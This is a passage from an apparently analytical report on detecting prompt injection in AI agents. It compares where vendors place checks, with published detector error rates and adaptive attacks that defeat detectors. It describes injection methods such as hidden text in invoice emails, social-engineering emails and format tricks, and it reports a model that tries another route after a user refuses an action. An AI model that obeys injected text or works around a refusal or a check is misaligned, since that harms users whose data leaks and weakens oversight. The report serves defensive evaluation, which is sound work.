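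### Evidence of accuracy

Zapier has not published how many injections the check catches or how many harmless texts it flags, and no independent test of it appears to be public. The detectors in the previous section had many weaknesses, but their developers published error rates that others could dispute.

Two outside assessments cover Zapier's products, but neither measures its injection detection. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents*, an entry in a database hosted by MIT, found no safety evaluations and no third-party testing of Agents. It also reports that Zapier's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, excluded the Agents website. The entry describes the product before AI Guardrails, so it shows only how little outside testing Agents had received by then. It lists independent audits of Zapier's general security controls, but these don't measure how well Zapier detects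 injections.

The other assessment is Adversa AI's *Zapier Agent Security Risks*, a security company's rating based on documents and earlier research. Adversa gave Zapier 1 point out of 3 for protection against malicious input, mainly because customers have to add the injection check themselves. It also cites an outside analysis's claim that AI Guardrails works only on a model's output. That is wrong for Zaps, since Spector's example puts the check before the model, though Zapier's setup instructions make this an easy mistake. Adversa's criticism that the check is optional is fair, but the rating provides no evidence about the check's accuracy.

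Customers therefore have to do their own testing, as Zapier advises. A small test would give them only a rough estimate. If the check caught 45 of 50 known injections, the true detection rate for similar attacks could plausibly be between 78 and 97 percent. Confirming a low false positive rate would take thousands of ordinary emails.

If a company did all this and found too many false alarms, it could not make the check less sensitive, because Zapier has no setting for that. It could only change what happens after an alarm, for example by sending flagged emails to a person instead of stopping the workflow. If the check missed too many injections, the company would have to add another detector or give the model fewer permissions.

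## Where the check is placed, and how other products place it

Zapier leaves customers to decide where in a workflow the injection check goes. Other vendors make more of that decision themselves, and their choices differ. Placement matters because a check can use only the information available at the point where it runs.

### One email, five places to check it

Suppose an email arrives with a genuine-looking invoice and a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest contract to an outside address. Later, the user asks an agent which invoices are due this week. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the email, proposes forwarding the contract and answers the question. Software could look for the injection at five points in this sequence.

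The earliest place to check is the mail gateway, which filters a company's mail before delivery. It can inspect the complete message, including the sender's details, invisible formatting and any attachment. Sublime used evidence like this to recognise the invoice emails of October 2026. A gateway can also detect that forty employees have received the same text. But it has no information about what the user will ask or which tools the agent has, and shared files and web pages never pass through it.

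The software can next run the check when the mailbox search returns its results. It then has exactly the text that the agent is about to read, and one check can cover emails, files, calendar entries and web pages. But a connector that converts an email to plain text may already have discarded evidence, such as formatting that made part of the email invisible.

Companies also tend to trust results from their own systems, as Hirschberg (2026) argues in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*. A support ticket comes from the company's own database, but a customer typed it, and a note in the sales records may be a pasted email. Whether a field needs a check therefore depends on who can write in it, regardless of who owns the system.

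A check on the model's full input covers the user's request, the developer's instructions and every earlier tool result together. It could catch an instruction split between two emails that look harmless separately. However, the filter may also flag the developer's own instructions, which is the problem Amazon's tags address.

The model also receives the whole conversation again at every step, so a filter can raise the same alarm repeatedly. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* describes a chatbot banned from discussing bananas. A customer asks about bananas, gets a refusal, and then can't book a flight because the filter keeps finding the word in the conversation. AWS recommends checking only the latest message or the last few, but acknowledges that some attacks extend over several turns. For an agent, limiting the check this way is safe only if another check has already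 covered each tool result on arrival.

A check on the proposed tool call can examine the function name and its arguments, such as which contract to forward and to what address. Cancelling the call before it runs prevents the harm. Ordinary code can also enforce exact rules at this point, such as the payment size limit in AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*. But the call alone doesn't show why the agent proposed it, and forwarding a contract to a lawyer looks the same as forwarding it to a thief except for the address.

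Hirschberg, the technology chief of ARMO, which sells security monitoring, argues that an injection can therefore pass two checks that both work as designed. The first passes the email because its content looks ordinary, the second passes the tool call because the agent is authorised to make it, and neither examines the connection between them. He suggests comparing each call with the agent's own history and treating a destination it has never used as a warning sign, but this would also flag the first message to every new supplier. He also overstates the problem when he says that no check covers both the email and the call. MELON and AttriGuard test whether retrieved text caused a tool call, although they need extra model runs.

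The last place to check is the final answer, just before the user's screen displays it. A check here can remove a link or image address that would carry private data out, which a check on tool calls would miss, but it comes too late to stop the agent from forwarding the contract.

Many applications also display an answer while the model is still producing it. Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work* describes a product that uses Amazon's filters. With models from other providers, the product holds the answer back in batches and releases each batch after checking it. If a later batch fails, the user has already received the earlier ones.

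### Amazon's guidance on tool calls

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the product behind Zapier's check, normally examines the prompt before the model runs and the response afterwards. In August 2026, AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* set out what this arrangement leaves exposed in an agent:

- Nothing checks the details of a tool call between the model's decision and the tool's execution.
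- Text from tools, MCP servers and other services can influence the agent before the model-level check evaluates it.
- The agent may treat misleading outside content as authoritative, for example when giving advice on loans or health.
- One agent can pass bad content to another without any check on what travels between them.

According to AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guardrail attached to a Bedrock agent covers the user's message and the agent's final answer, but not the tools' inputs or outputs. The invoice email would reach the model from the mailbox unchecked unless the developer added a separate call to the filter.

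AWS's August guidance proposes three checkpoints, implemented as hooks in the Strands Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A hook is code that a developer attaches to run automatically at a set moment. The first hook checks incoming text before the agent starts on a request. The second checks the details of each tool call and can cancel it. The third checks what a tool returns and can replace it with a notice that the guardrail blocked the content.

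In the invoice example, the defence depends almost entirely on the last hook. AWS intends the opening checkpoint to cover data from MCP servers and document searches as well as the user's words, but its sample code reads only the most recent user message, and the email arrives after that check has run. The hook on tool calls sends each piece of text in the call to the filter separately, and a file name or an email address on its own is unlikely to look like an attack. The code also skips any value that isn't a text string, so a developer would have to extend it to cover a list of recipients.

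### Whether Amazon's attack filter covers tool results

A developer who submits text to Bedrock's filter must label it as input or output. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), "input" is for content from a user, and "output" applies the rules meant for a model's responses. The sample code labels the details of a tool call as input and the tool's results as output. If the prompt-attack filter runs only on input, the last hook would screen the invoice email for things like hate speech and personal data but not for prompt injection.

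AWS's documentation does not settle the question:

- On its page about prompt attacks, AWS shows a request format with settings for input only. The instructions for the web console on the same page mention separate filter levels for prompts and responses.
- AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* has an example with an output setting for five categories of harmful content. Prompt attacks are not among them, and AWS describes the strictness of that filter in terms of what the user provides.
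- In AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, an output setting is compulsory for every type of filter, including prompt attacks, with no explanation of what it does for that type.

Redpanda, whose product depends on this filter, tells its customers that prompt-attack detection applies only to input. Most of Amazon's pages suggest the same, but none states it explicitly.

A developer can avoid the uncertainty by labelling tool results as input. This is consistent with AWS's post on Bedrock Agents, which advises tagging outside data as user input so that the attack filter covers it. The rules for output then no longer apply to that text, so a developer who wants both sets of rules has to make and pay for two calls. Submitting a known injection once as input and once as output would show how the filter behaves.

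A newer Amazon service has a similar weakness in its sample code. AWS released it in June 2026 so that developers could run individual checks at any step of an agent's work. The service returns a score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, and the developer decides how to respond. *Concepts*, an AWS guide to the service, lists "system", "user" and "assistant" as the permitted labels for text, with none for tool results.

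The sample agent in AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* checks the user's message for prompt attacks. It labels tool results as the assistant's words and checks them only for violence, hate and personal data. A developer who copied this code would have a check at each stage, but none for injections in the emails the agent reads. The sample also stops a request only if it scores 0.8 or more. In AWS's demonstration, a crude demand to ignore all previous instructions scored exactly 0.8, so a subtler attack could easily fall below the threshold.

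Developers can also put the check outside the agent. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) describes optional checks, available since June 2026, at a gateway between agents and their tools. They cover the input to each call and the output of each authorised action. Developers don't each have to remember to attach a hook, but the checks cover only calls that go through the gateway.

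### Amazon's maturity levels

AWS tells developers to check all retrieved content for prompt attacks before it enters the model's context. In AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, outside content is the source of input that developers most often miss. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* turns the advice into five levels by which a company can judge itself:

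| Level | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Checks the user's own messages, if anything, and trusts tool results |
| 2. Emerging | Runs attack detection mainly on user messages and on answers shown to users, with inconsistent coverage of tool results |
| 3. Defined | Assigns a check to every source of input and blocks detected attacks |
| 4. Proactive | Retunes the filters periodically on labelled samples of real traffic and sets alarms for unusual increases in blocked content |
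| 5. Optimized | Retunes automatically on a schedule and feeds in evidence from real attacks and security tests |

The invoice email is certain to be checked only at level 3 and above. The levels measure how thorough a company's process is, so a company could reach level 3 with a filter that misses most injections. AWS makes false positive and false negative rates "primary metrics" only at level 5, but a company would need them at level 3, when it starts blocking, to know whether the filter does more good than harm.

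### Placement in other products

Some products have the check built in. ClickUp, which makes project and task management software, runs one inside its assistant, Brain, and its Super Agents. MachineMail, which provides email addresses for AI agents, launched in early November 2026 and scores each incoming message for hostile intent, according to Neely's *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (2026). Microsoft offers Prompt Shields to developers who build their own applications. Google's row in this table reflects the protections it announced after Nassi and colleagues' calendar attacks in 2025.

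| Product | Where the check applies | Default | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickUp Brain and Super Agents | Content the agent reads, with enforcement before an action | On, and customers cannot turn it off | Asks the user to confirm |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | User input and tool responses | Developers enable it | Labels the text and can block it |
| Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock Agents | User's message and final answer | Developers attach it | Blocks or only reports |
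| Gemini in Google Workspace | Retrieved content, certain actions, links in answers | On for all users | Filters instructions, asks for confirmation, removes links |
| MachineMail | Incoming mail, before the agent reads it | On | Scores the message |

ClickUp separates detection from enforcement. The agent starts work immediately while a separate check examines the content it is reading. The agent can keep reading and reasoning whatever the check finds. The software intervenes only if the agent tries to change something in the workspace, send a message, contact an outside service or run code.

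In the invoice example, ClickUp's software would pause the agent when it tried to forward the contract. It would not stop the agent from describing a fake invoice as urgent, because ClickUp never blocks reading and does not list answering a question among the actions it controls. ClickUp does not explain what happens if the agent attempts an action before the check has finished.

Microsoft calls indirect injections "document attacks". It states explicitly that Prompt Shields looks for them in tool responses as well as in user input, a point that Amazon's documentation leaves unclear. The check on tool responses works only with tools that support it, so a developer has to confirm that the mail or calendar connector does.

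Google places protections at several points in Gemini, so a later one may catch an attack that an earlier one misses, although Miggo's calendar attack still succeeded. Google also sells developers a separate service, Model Armor, which screens prompts and model responses in other applications.

Like a mail gateway, MachineMail's check examines every message before it can mislead the agent, but does not cover other sources. An agent that also reads web pages or shared files needs another check for those. Neely gives no figures for the accuracy of the scoring and does not describe what happens to a message with a bad score.

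### Choosing a response

Once a check raises an alarm, the software can block something, remove the suspicious passage, warn the model or ask the user.

The damage from blocking depends on how much the software discards. In AWS's August sample, an alarm on a tool call cancels only that call. An alarm on the user's message replaces the new request with a notice that the guardrail has blocked it. An alarm on a tool result replaces the whole result, so if a mailbox search returns twelve emails in a single result and one contains an injection, the agent loses all twelve. A false alarm would do the same damage, and each extra email makes one more likely, as with a long thread checked in pieces. Checking each email separately would limit the loss to one message.

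AWS recommends blocking prompt attacks even when the filter has low confidence, because the potential harm is severe. Bedrock's "high" setting does this, while "low" blocks only when the filter has high confidence. In its best-practice guide, AWS suggests starting at "high" and lowering the setting if it blocks too much legitimate work. It also recommends trying the filter on live traffic in a mode that reports detections without acting on them. This lets a company count false alarms before they disrupt work, although the filter doesn't block any attacks during the trial. AWS warns that overly broad filters lead teams to weaken them or turn them off, so skipping the trial is also risky.

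Removing only the suspicious passage lets the agent complete more of its task. It could still read the invoice and report its due date after the software deleted the hidden instruction. PromptArmor does this with a large model, which adds the delay that He and colleagues measured. The cleaning model can also delete something the user needed or leave part of the attack behind. Bedrock's filter can mask personal details within a text, but for prompt attacks AWS offers only blocking or reporting.

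Warning the model leaves the text in place and relies on the model to treat it cautiously. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, re-encodes every outside document in base-64, whether or not a detector has flagged it. Base-64 writes the same content in different characters, and the model is told to trust text in that form less. Microsoft reported that in experiments with GPT models, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50 percent to below 2 percent without making the models worse at their tasks.

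Base-64 encoding makes the input about a third longer. Microsoft left Spotlighting off by default, according to the 2025 version of its documentation. A warning doesn't cause any emails to be lost, but it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

Asking the user avoids losing work to a false alarm if someone is there to answer, but it also takes up the user's attention. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the detector raised about 22 false alarms for every real one, and a user who saw them all would soon learn to click "confirm" automatically. ClickUp asks less often because it waits until the agent tries to act, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt a user who just wanted a summary. But one flagged item affects the rest of the conversation, so a harmless newsletter could trigger confirmations for unrelated actions later.

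ClickUp tells users that they can safely confirm if they trust the content. Users would find that difficult to judge from its sample message, which tells them that something in the content looked suspicious but doesn't identify the passage or its author. For the invoice email, it would be more useful to ask whether the user wants to send this contract to this address. Even if the user refuses, a misled model could return with a different harmful request. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, for example, the model uses a refusal as further information and tries another way to proceed.

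During a scheduled overnight run, nobody is available to approve a flagged action, so ClickUp applies a workspace policy that either stops the action or allows it and records the detection for an administrator. If the policy is to stop the action, a false alarm leaves the work undone until someone reads the agent's output. If the policy is to allow it, the administrator may find out only after the agent has, for example, forwarded a contract.

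All these responses depend on how long the software waits for the check. If it waits for each check before running the model, every check adds to the delay. An agent that makes six tool calls, with a check before and after each and one at the start, needs 13 checks. At an assumed 0.3 seconds each, they would add about four seconds. Running the check alongside the model avoids most of that delay, but the company pays for the model's work even if the check then blocks it. The model has also read the suspicious text by then, so this protects the user only if the software holds back actions and answers until the check finishes.

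Redpanda's software rejects a request if the filter cannot complete its check. This prevents unchecked text from getting through, but it also means that a filter outage stops the agent.

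## Why detectors miss attacks and flag harmless messages

Wherever a check runs, it has to tell injections from ordinary messages. This is hard with office email because many messages are requests, and the agent is supposed to act on some of them.

### The missing context

In its March 2026 article on ChatGPT's defences, OpenAI criticises "AI firewalling", in which software between the agent and the outside world sorts incoming text into injections and regular input. OpenAI says these systems usually miss fully developed attacks. The most effective injections now resemble social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) more than commands to ignore earlier instructions. OpenAI compares detecting them to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

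One example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The sender appeared to be following up on a meeting about a company restructuring and listed several routine tasks. One task was to send an employee's personal details to what the sender described as a compliance system, and the email said the assistant had permission to do so. The attack worked in 50 percent of tests.

That figure depends on the user's request, which suited the attacker. The user asked ChatGPT to research the day's email in depth and check every source that might say something about a new employee process. A request for a short summary might have produced a lower rate. The figure also measures ChatGPT's behaviour, and OpenAI does not report how often detectors missed the email.

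To recognise this email as an attack, a reader would have to know whether the meeting took place, whether the sender works for the company and whether the compliance system is real. An employee could ask a colleague, but a detector that receives only the text cannot check any of this. A genuine email from the personnel department might use almost the same words. More training would not solve the problem, because a classifier that gives two identical texts the same score has to flag both or neither.

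Some detectors use more than the text of a message. A mail gateway can examine the sender's details, and AttriGuard tests whether the retrieved text caused the tool call. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) measured how much it helps to know the user's request. Two general-purpose models received the request along with each tool result and judged whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless results, they caught between 54 and 78 percent of injections in two simulated agent environments. The best small classifier, from Horizon-Labs, did not see the request and caught 82 and 100 percent. The two general-purpose models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might make better use of the request. But it still could not determine from the request whether the restructuring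 meeting had happened.

The argument also applies to only some injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 38,675 injections, most of them from real web pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. It classes 96 percent as explicitly worded and the rest as indirect or stealthy. The researchers found the pages with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, which would tend to miss subtle attacks, so the true share of subtle ones is probably higher. Even so, many injections are blunt enough for a detector to recognise from the text alone.

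### Attackers who adapt to the detector

An attacker whose simple injection fails can write a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the team chose the automated attacks it thought most likely to work, which used the results of earlier attempts to refine later ones. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

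With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, they found the following on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (text marking) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

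PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed about half as many tasks with it as without it. MELON stopped every fixed attack but few of the adaptive ones. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the automated attack got past MELON in 76 percent of cases without knowledge of the defence, and in 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked. In separate tests on short language tasks, the attacks got past DataSentinel every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

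The Spotlighting result applies to a version that marks text with special delimiters, not to the base-64 version in Microsoft's product.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email may not have. After each attempt, the automated attack received the detector's verdict and confidence score. It could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, because the team wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, not how much work it would take. These conditions are realistic for detectors that anyone can download and run, such as Protect AI's, but less realistic for Zapier's check, which apparently returns a status without a score.

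Most successful attacks needed far fewer than 800 attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 attempts without a defence, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. Needing two to four times as many attempts would discourage some attackers, but not one with a valuable target.

Most individual submissions to the competition failed, although at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated attack attempted. The automated attack succeeded in 69 percent of those scenarios. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. An attacker who sends only one email is therefore much less likely to succeed than the table suggests.

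The 12 defences did not include Amazon's filter, which Zapier's check uses. Google's Model Armor was the only proprietary product among the four detectors. The results for Model Armor suggest that keeping a detector's workings secret is not enough to protect it, but they don't give a success rate for Amazon's filter. Independent tests of commercial detectors are still scarce, and Liu's comparison of 15 detectors in October 2026 excluded any detector available only through a company's own service.

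Research from 2026 supports the main finding with newer models. Chen and colleagues trained a detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and had it screen web pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 95 percent of pages containing the original injections. When an automated attacker could revise each injection over up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 84 percent of tasks, compared with 94 percent without the detector. The detector helped more when the attacker had only eight attempts, reducing its success rate from 79 to 60 percent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a much smaller test in which a detector caught 19 of 20 injections at first and none of 20 after the attacks were adapted to it.

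Retraining a detector on the attacks it missed can make it flag far more harmless content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with a detector for agents that browse the web. Before retraining, the attacks succeeded in 91.5 percent of cases against one agent and 87 percent against another. After retraining, none succeeded, but the false positive rate rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent with the first agent and 76.7 percent with the second. The attack pages contained pop-ups with malicious instructions, and the harmless pages contained pop-ups with legitimate notices. The retrained detector also flagged more than 40 percent of harmless pop-ups from a different test collection, so it had probably learned to react to pop-ups regardless of their content.

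### Hidden text, formats and languages

A person reads an email as the mail program displays it, but software may read the underlying code or plain text that a connector has extracted from that code. Attackers exploit this difference with hidden text, as in the fraudulent invoice emails of October 2026. The difference also matters to defenders because the detector and the agent may receive different versions of the same message.

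Chen and colleagues measured how much a web page's format affects injection detection. They prepared each page as HTML (the page's code), Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. They made sure the injection survived in all four, so if a detector caught it in one and missed it in another, the format caused the difference.

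GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 74 percent of attacks in its best text format and flagged 88 percent in at least one of the three text formats. A developer could run the model on all three, but this would produce more false alarms. Some models did much worse on screenshots than on text. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78 percent on its best text format to 38 percent on screenshots.

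In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of injection, including those that assign the agent a false role, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore previous instructions. A detector that passes a quick test with a well-known phrase could therefore do badly on other attacks.

An injection and the page containing it may also be in different languages. In 24 percent of the BrowseSafe++ pairs, the two had no language in common, usually because the injection was in English and the page was in another language. A detector for such pages has to handle both. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 66 percent of a set of English injections and 53 percent of a Russian set, while another model, YuFeng-XGuard, caught about 90 percent of both. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but YuFeng-XGuard's result suggests that weakness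 in Russian comes from training and isn't common to all detectors.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. Li and Liu traced many of these errors to single words, such as "ignore". Such errors are also common in text that contains no instructions. In one simulated banking task, a user asked the agent to change a password, and the banking tool returned a short confirmation. PIGuard, which was designed to reduce over-defence, gave this confirmation the highest possible score, 1.00. Software that discards flagged results would have failed the task even though nobody had attacked it.

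Zhuowen Liu found this case by running the correct tool calls for every task in AgentDojo with no attack present, so that every alarm had to be false. Four of the 15 detectors show how widely the results varied:

| Detector | Harmless tool results flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | Injections caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
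| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, Protect AI's detector flagged 67 percent of harmless results, and Horizon-Labs' detector flagged 0.7 percent. The worst detector in the comparison flagged more than 90 percent.

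Protect AI's detector flagged only 1.2 percent of ordinary business emails and 0.5 percent of web pages. A company that tested it on a folder of old emails would expect few false alarms, then find that it interrupted most of the agent's work. Tool results contain field names, dates and identifiers that ordinary prose does not, and these seem to cause false positives in some classifiers. In another part of the test, removing the field names reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20 to 6.7 percent and barely changed the share of injections it caught. Customers should test a detector on exactly what the agent receives, including everything the connector adds.

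At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections and flagged a fifth of the harmless results in the same test. Many harmless results scored as high as the attacks, so raising the threshold enough to let 99 percent of harmless results through also let through nearly all the injections.

PIGuard, by contrast, caught 95 percent of injections on BIPIA at the same 1 percent false positive rate. Mozilla.ai's comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, also used BIPIA's emails and tables, and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. But PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA. These did not contain the exact attacks in Liu's test, but they had the same layout and came from the same source. PIGuard had also seen most of the attacks in the τ-bench test during training, as short prompts,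 yet it caught these no more often than the ones it had not seen, so familiarity with the surrounding format mattered more than familiarity with the attack.

Horizon-Labs trained its detector on injections inside documents and tool results, and Liu found no BIPIA, AgentDojo or τ-bench attack text in the training sources. The detector's results are good evidence that over-defence is avoidable, at least in these simulations. They are weaker evidence that it resists attacks, because Liu used fixed attacks and treats the detection rates as upper limits. The detector also caught only 38 percent of the BIPIA injections.

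Large models make the same kind of error. Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to look for injections in web pages, including clean copies from which they had left the injection out:

| Model | Clean pages flagged, across three text formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8–4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.8–15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1–21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.0–27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9–71.1% |

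Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which a model can mistake for orders to the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms, but GPT-6 Astra had a better F1 score because it caught more attacks. The GPT-4o judge in Zhu and colleagues' test had much better rates than either, with no false alarms on AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a detector will be accurate just because it uses a large model.

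BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters, flagged between 1.4 and 7.4 percent of the same clean pages and had a higher F1 score than any of the large models. But its developers trained and tested it on different pages from the same collection, and PIGuard's results on BIPIA are a reason to expect it to do worse on pages from other sources.

### The case for a cheap filter

A detector can still be worth using even if most of these criticisms are right. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors limited but useful, since they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models. Few attackers will make dozens of attempts on an ordinary mailbox, so stopping the first crude attempt has some value.

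A separate check can also catch injections that the agent's own model recognises but still follows. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models ordinary tasks on pages with injections, and separately asked the same models whether those pages contained an injection. When asked only to detect injections, the models flagged the page in 74 percent of the cases where they followed the injection during a task. Using the same model as a separate detector would also have produced that model's false alarms.

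The value of stopping crude attacks depends on how many of them would have worked. Without a detector, the original injections succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 41 of 1,024 tasks. BrowseSafe-Guard reduced this to 14, but on the clean versions of the same pages, the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 1,002 to 934. The detector prevented 27 successful attacks, and the agent completed 68 fewer legitimate tasks, in a test with as many attacked pages as clean ones. Clean pages would be far more common in ordinary use, so the ratio of lost tasks to prevented attacks would be worse.

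A stolen contract can do more harm than many failed summaries, so this count alone is not enough to judge whether the detector is worth having. Its developers could also make it less sensitive, which would remove most of the interruptions for a small loss in detection. At a stricter threshold on Markdown pages, its false positive rate fell from 7.4 to 0.9 percent, while its F1 score fell from 93 to 91 percent.

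The case for an inexpensive filter also depends on nobody relaxing other protections because of it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors that give a real attack a very low score, which the surrounding software treats as strong evidence of safety. If an agent skips a confirmation because an email scored 0.01, a missed attack could do more damage than it would have without the detector.

### Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser

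Tests that Anthropic published in May 2026 suggest that detection can sometimes stop much more than crude attacks. The tests compared Claude Opus 4.8 with and without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. For the browser test, professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, developed injections for 129 simulated web environments. With the model's extended reasoning turned on, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded without the safeguards and 0.5 percent succeeded with them.

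The safeguards include probes of the model's internal activations, like the one Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion. For its browser extension, Anthropic also describes classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive page elements, and an intervention that changes Claude's behaviour after an alarm. Unlike a filter that receives only the web page, a probe reads the state of a model that is also processing the user's request and the earlier conversation, so it may pick up some of the context that OpenAI considers missing, but it still cannot establish whether a meeting took place.

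The same safeguards were much less effective in other settings:

| Setting | One attempt, without safeguards | One attempt, with safeguards | Repeated attempts, without | Repeated attempts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (10 attempts) | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Coding (200 attempts) | 7.0% | 2.1% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use (200 attempts) | 7.1% | 5.1% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The last two columns give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the "computer use" test, the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. That test had only 14 cases, so the rise from 50 to 57.1 percent is a difference of one case, and Anthropic does not consider it significant.

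The browser figure may be so low partly because the red-teamers developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against Opus 4.8. With safeguards, 4.2 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, a higher rate than against Opus 4.8. If the red-teamers did not have to get past the safeguards while developing the attacks, the test resembles the fixed-attack column in Nasr and colleagues' results more than the adaptive one. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts to refine its approach, and the safeguards helped much less. Anthropic's tables also do not report how many legitimate tasks the safeguards interrupted.

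Anthropic has since released stronger models, and it reported no successful attacks on one of them, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Like the 0.5 percent figure, that result describes Anthropic's own software. VentureBeat points out that developers who use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's programming interface get the model without these safeguards. A company that built its own mail agent that way would need its own detector and could not expect the 0.5 percent figure to apply.

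## How well the models themselves resist

An injection that gets past every detector still fails if the agent's model ignores it and carries on with the user's task. The two main ways developers can make this more likely are to mark retrieved text as data, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request, and to train the model on attacks until it learns to resist them.

### Marking text and training on attacks

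Marking takes place while the agent is running. Before passing an email to the model, the application alters the text in a way the model can recognise. It can put a marker at each end, insert an unusual character between the words, or re-encode the whole text, as Microsoft's Spotlighting does. In the instructions, the developer tells the model to treat text in this form as material to work on and not to follow any orders in it.

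Marking only the start and end of untrusted text is the weakest version, because the middle of a long email is unchanged and an attacker who can guess the marker can imitate it. Altering every word avoids both problems, but the model has to be capable enough to read the result. The model may still follow instructions in marked text, and markers did almost nothing to stop Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

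Training changes the model itself. In adversarial training, the developer repeats a cycle like this one:

1. An attacker, usually another model, writes an injection and puts it in an email or web page that the model will read during a task.
2. The model attempts the task.
3. A grader checks whether the model finished the user's task and whether it did anything the injection asked for.
4. The model earns a high reward only if it finished the task and ignored the injection. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

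The reward has to depend on both results, because a model that refused to open any email would resist every injection and be useless as an assistant.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model built for this purpose. OpenAI trained it by self-play against a defender, so the attacks got harder as the defender got better. OpenAI then used the same approach to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Google also lists adversarial training among Gemini's defences.

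A model learns from examples, so it most reliably resists attacks like those it trained on. Training can also make a model treat harmless content as an attack. OpenAI found that its newer models sometimes mistook ordinary obstacles in a test for prompt injections, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Detectors raise similar false alarms, but an administrator can adjust a detector's threshold to reduce them and can't do the same for a model.

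### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

In late 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported. At least one attack succeeded 33.6 percent of the time within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. Those were good results for the time, since attack success rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92 percent.

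If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

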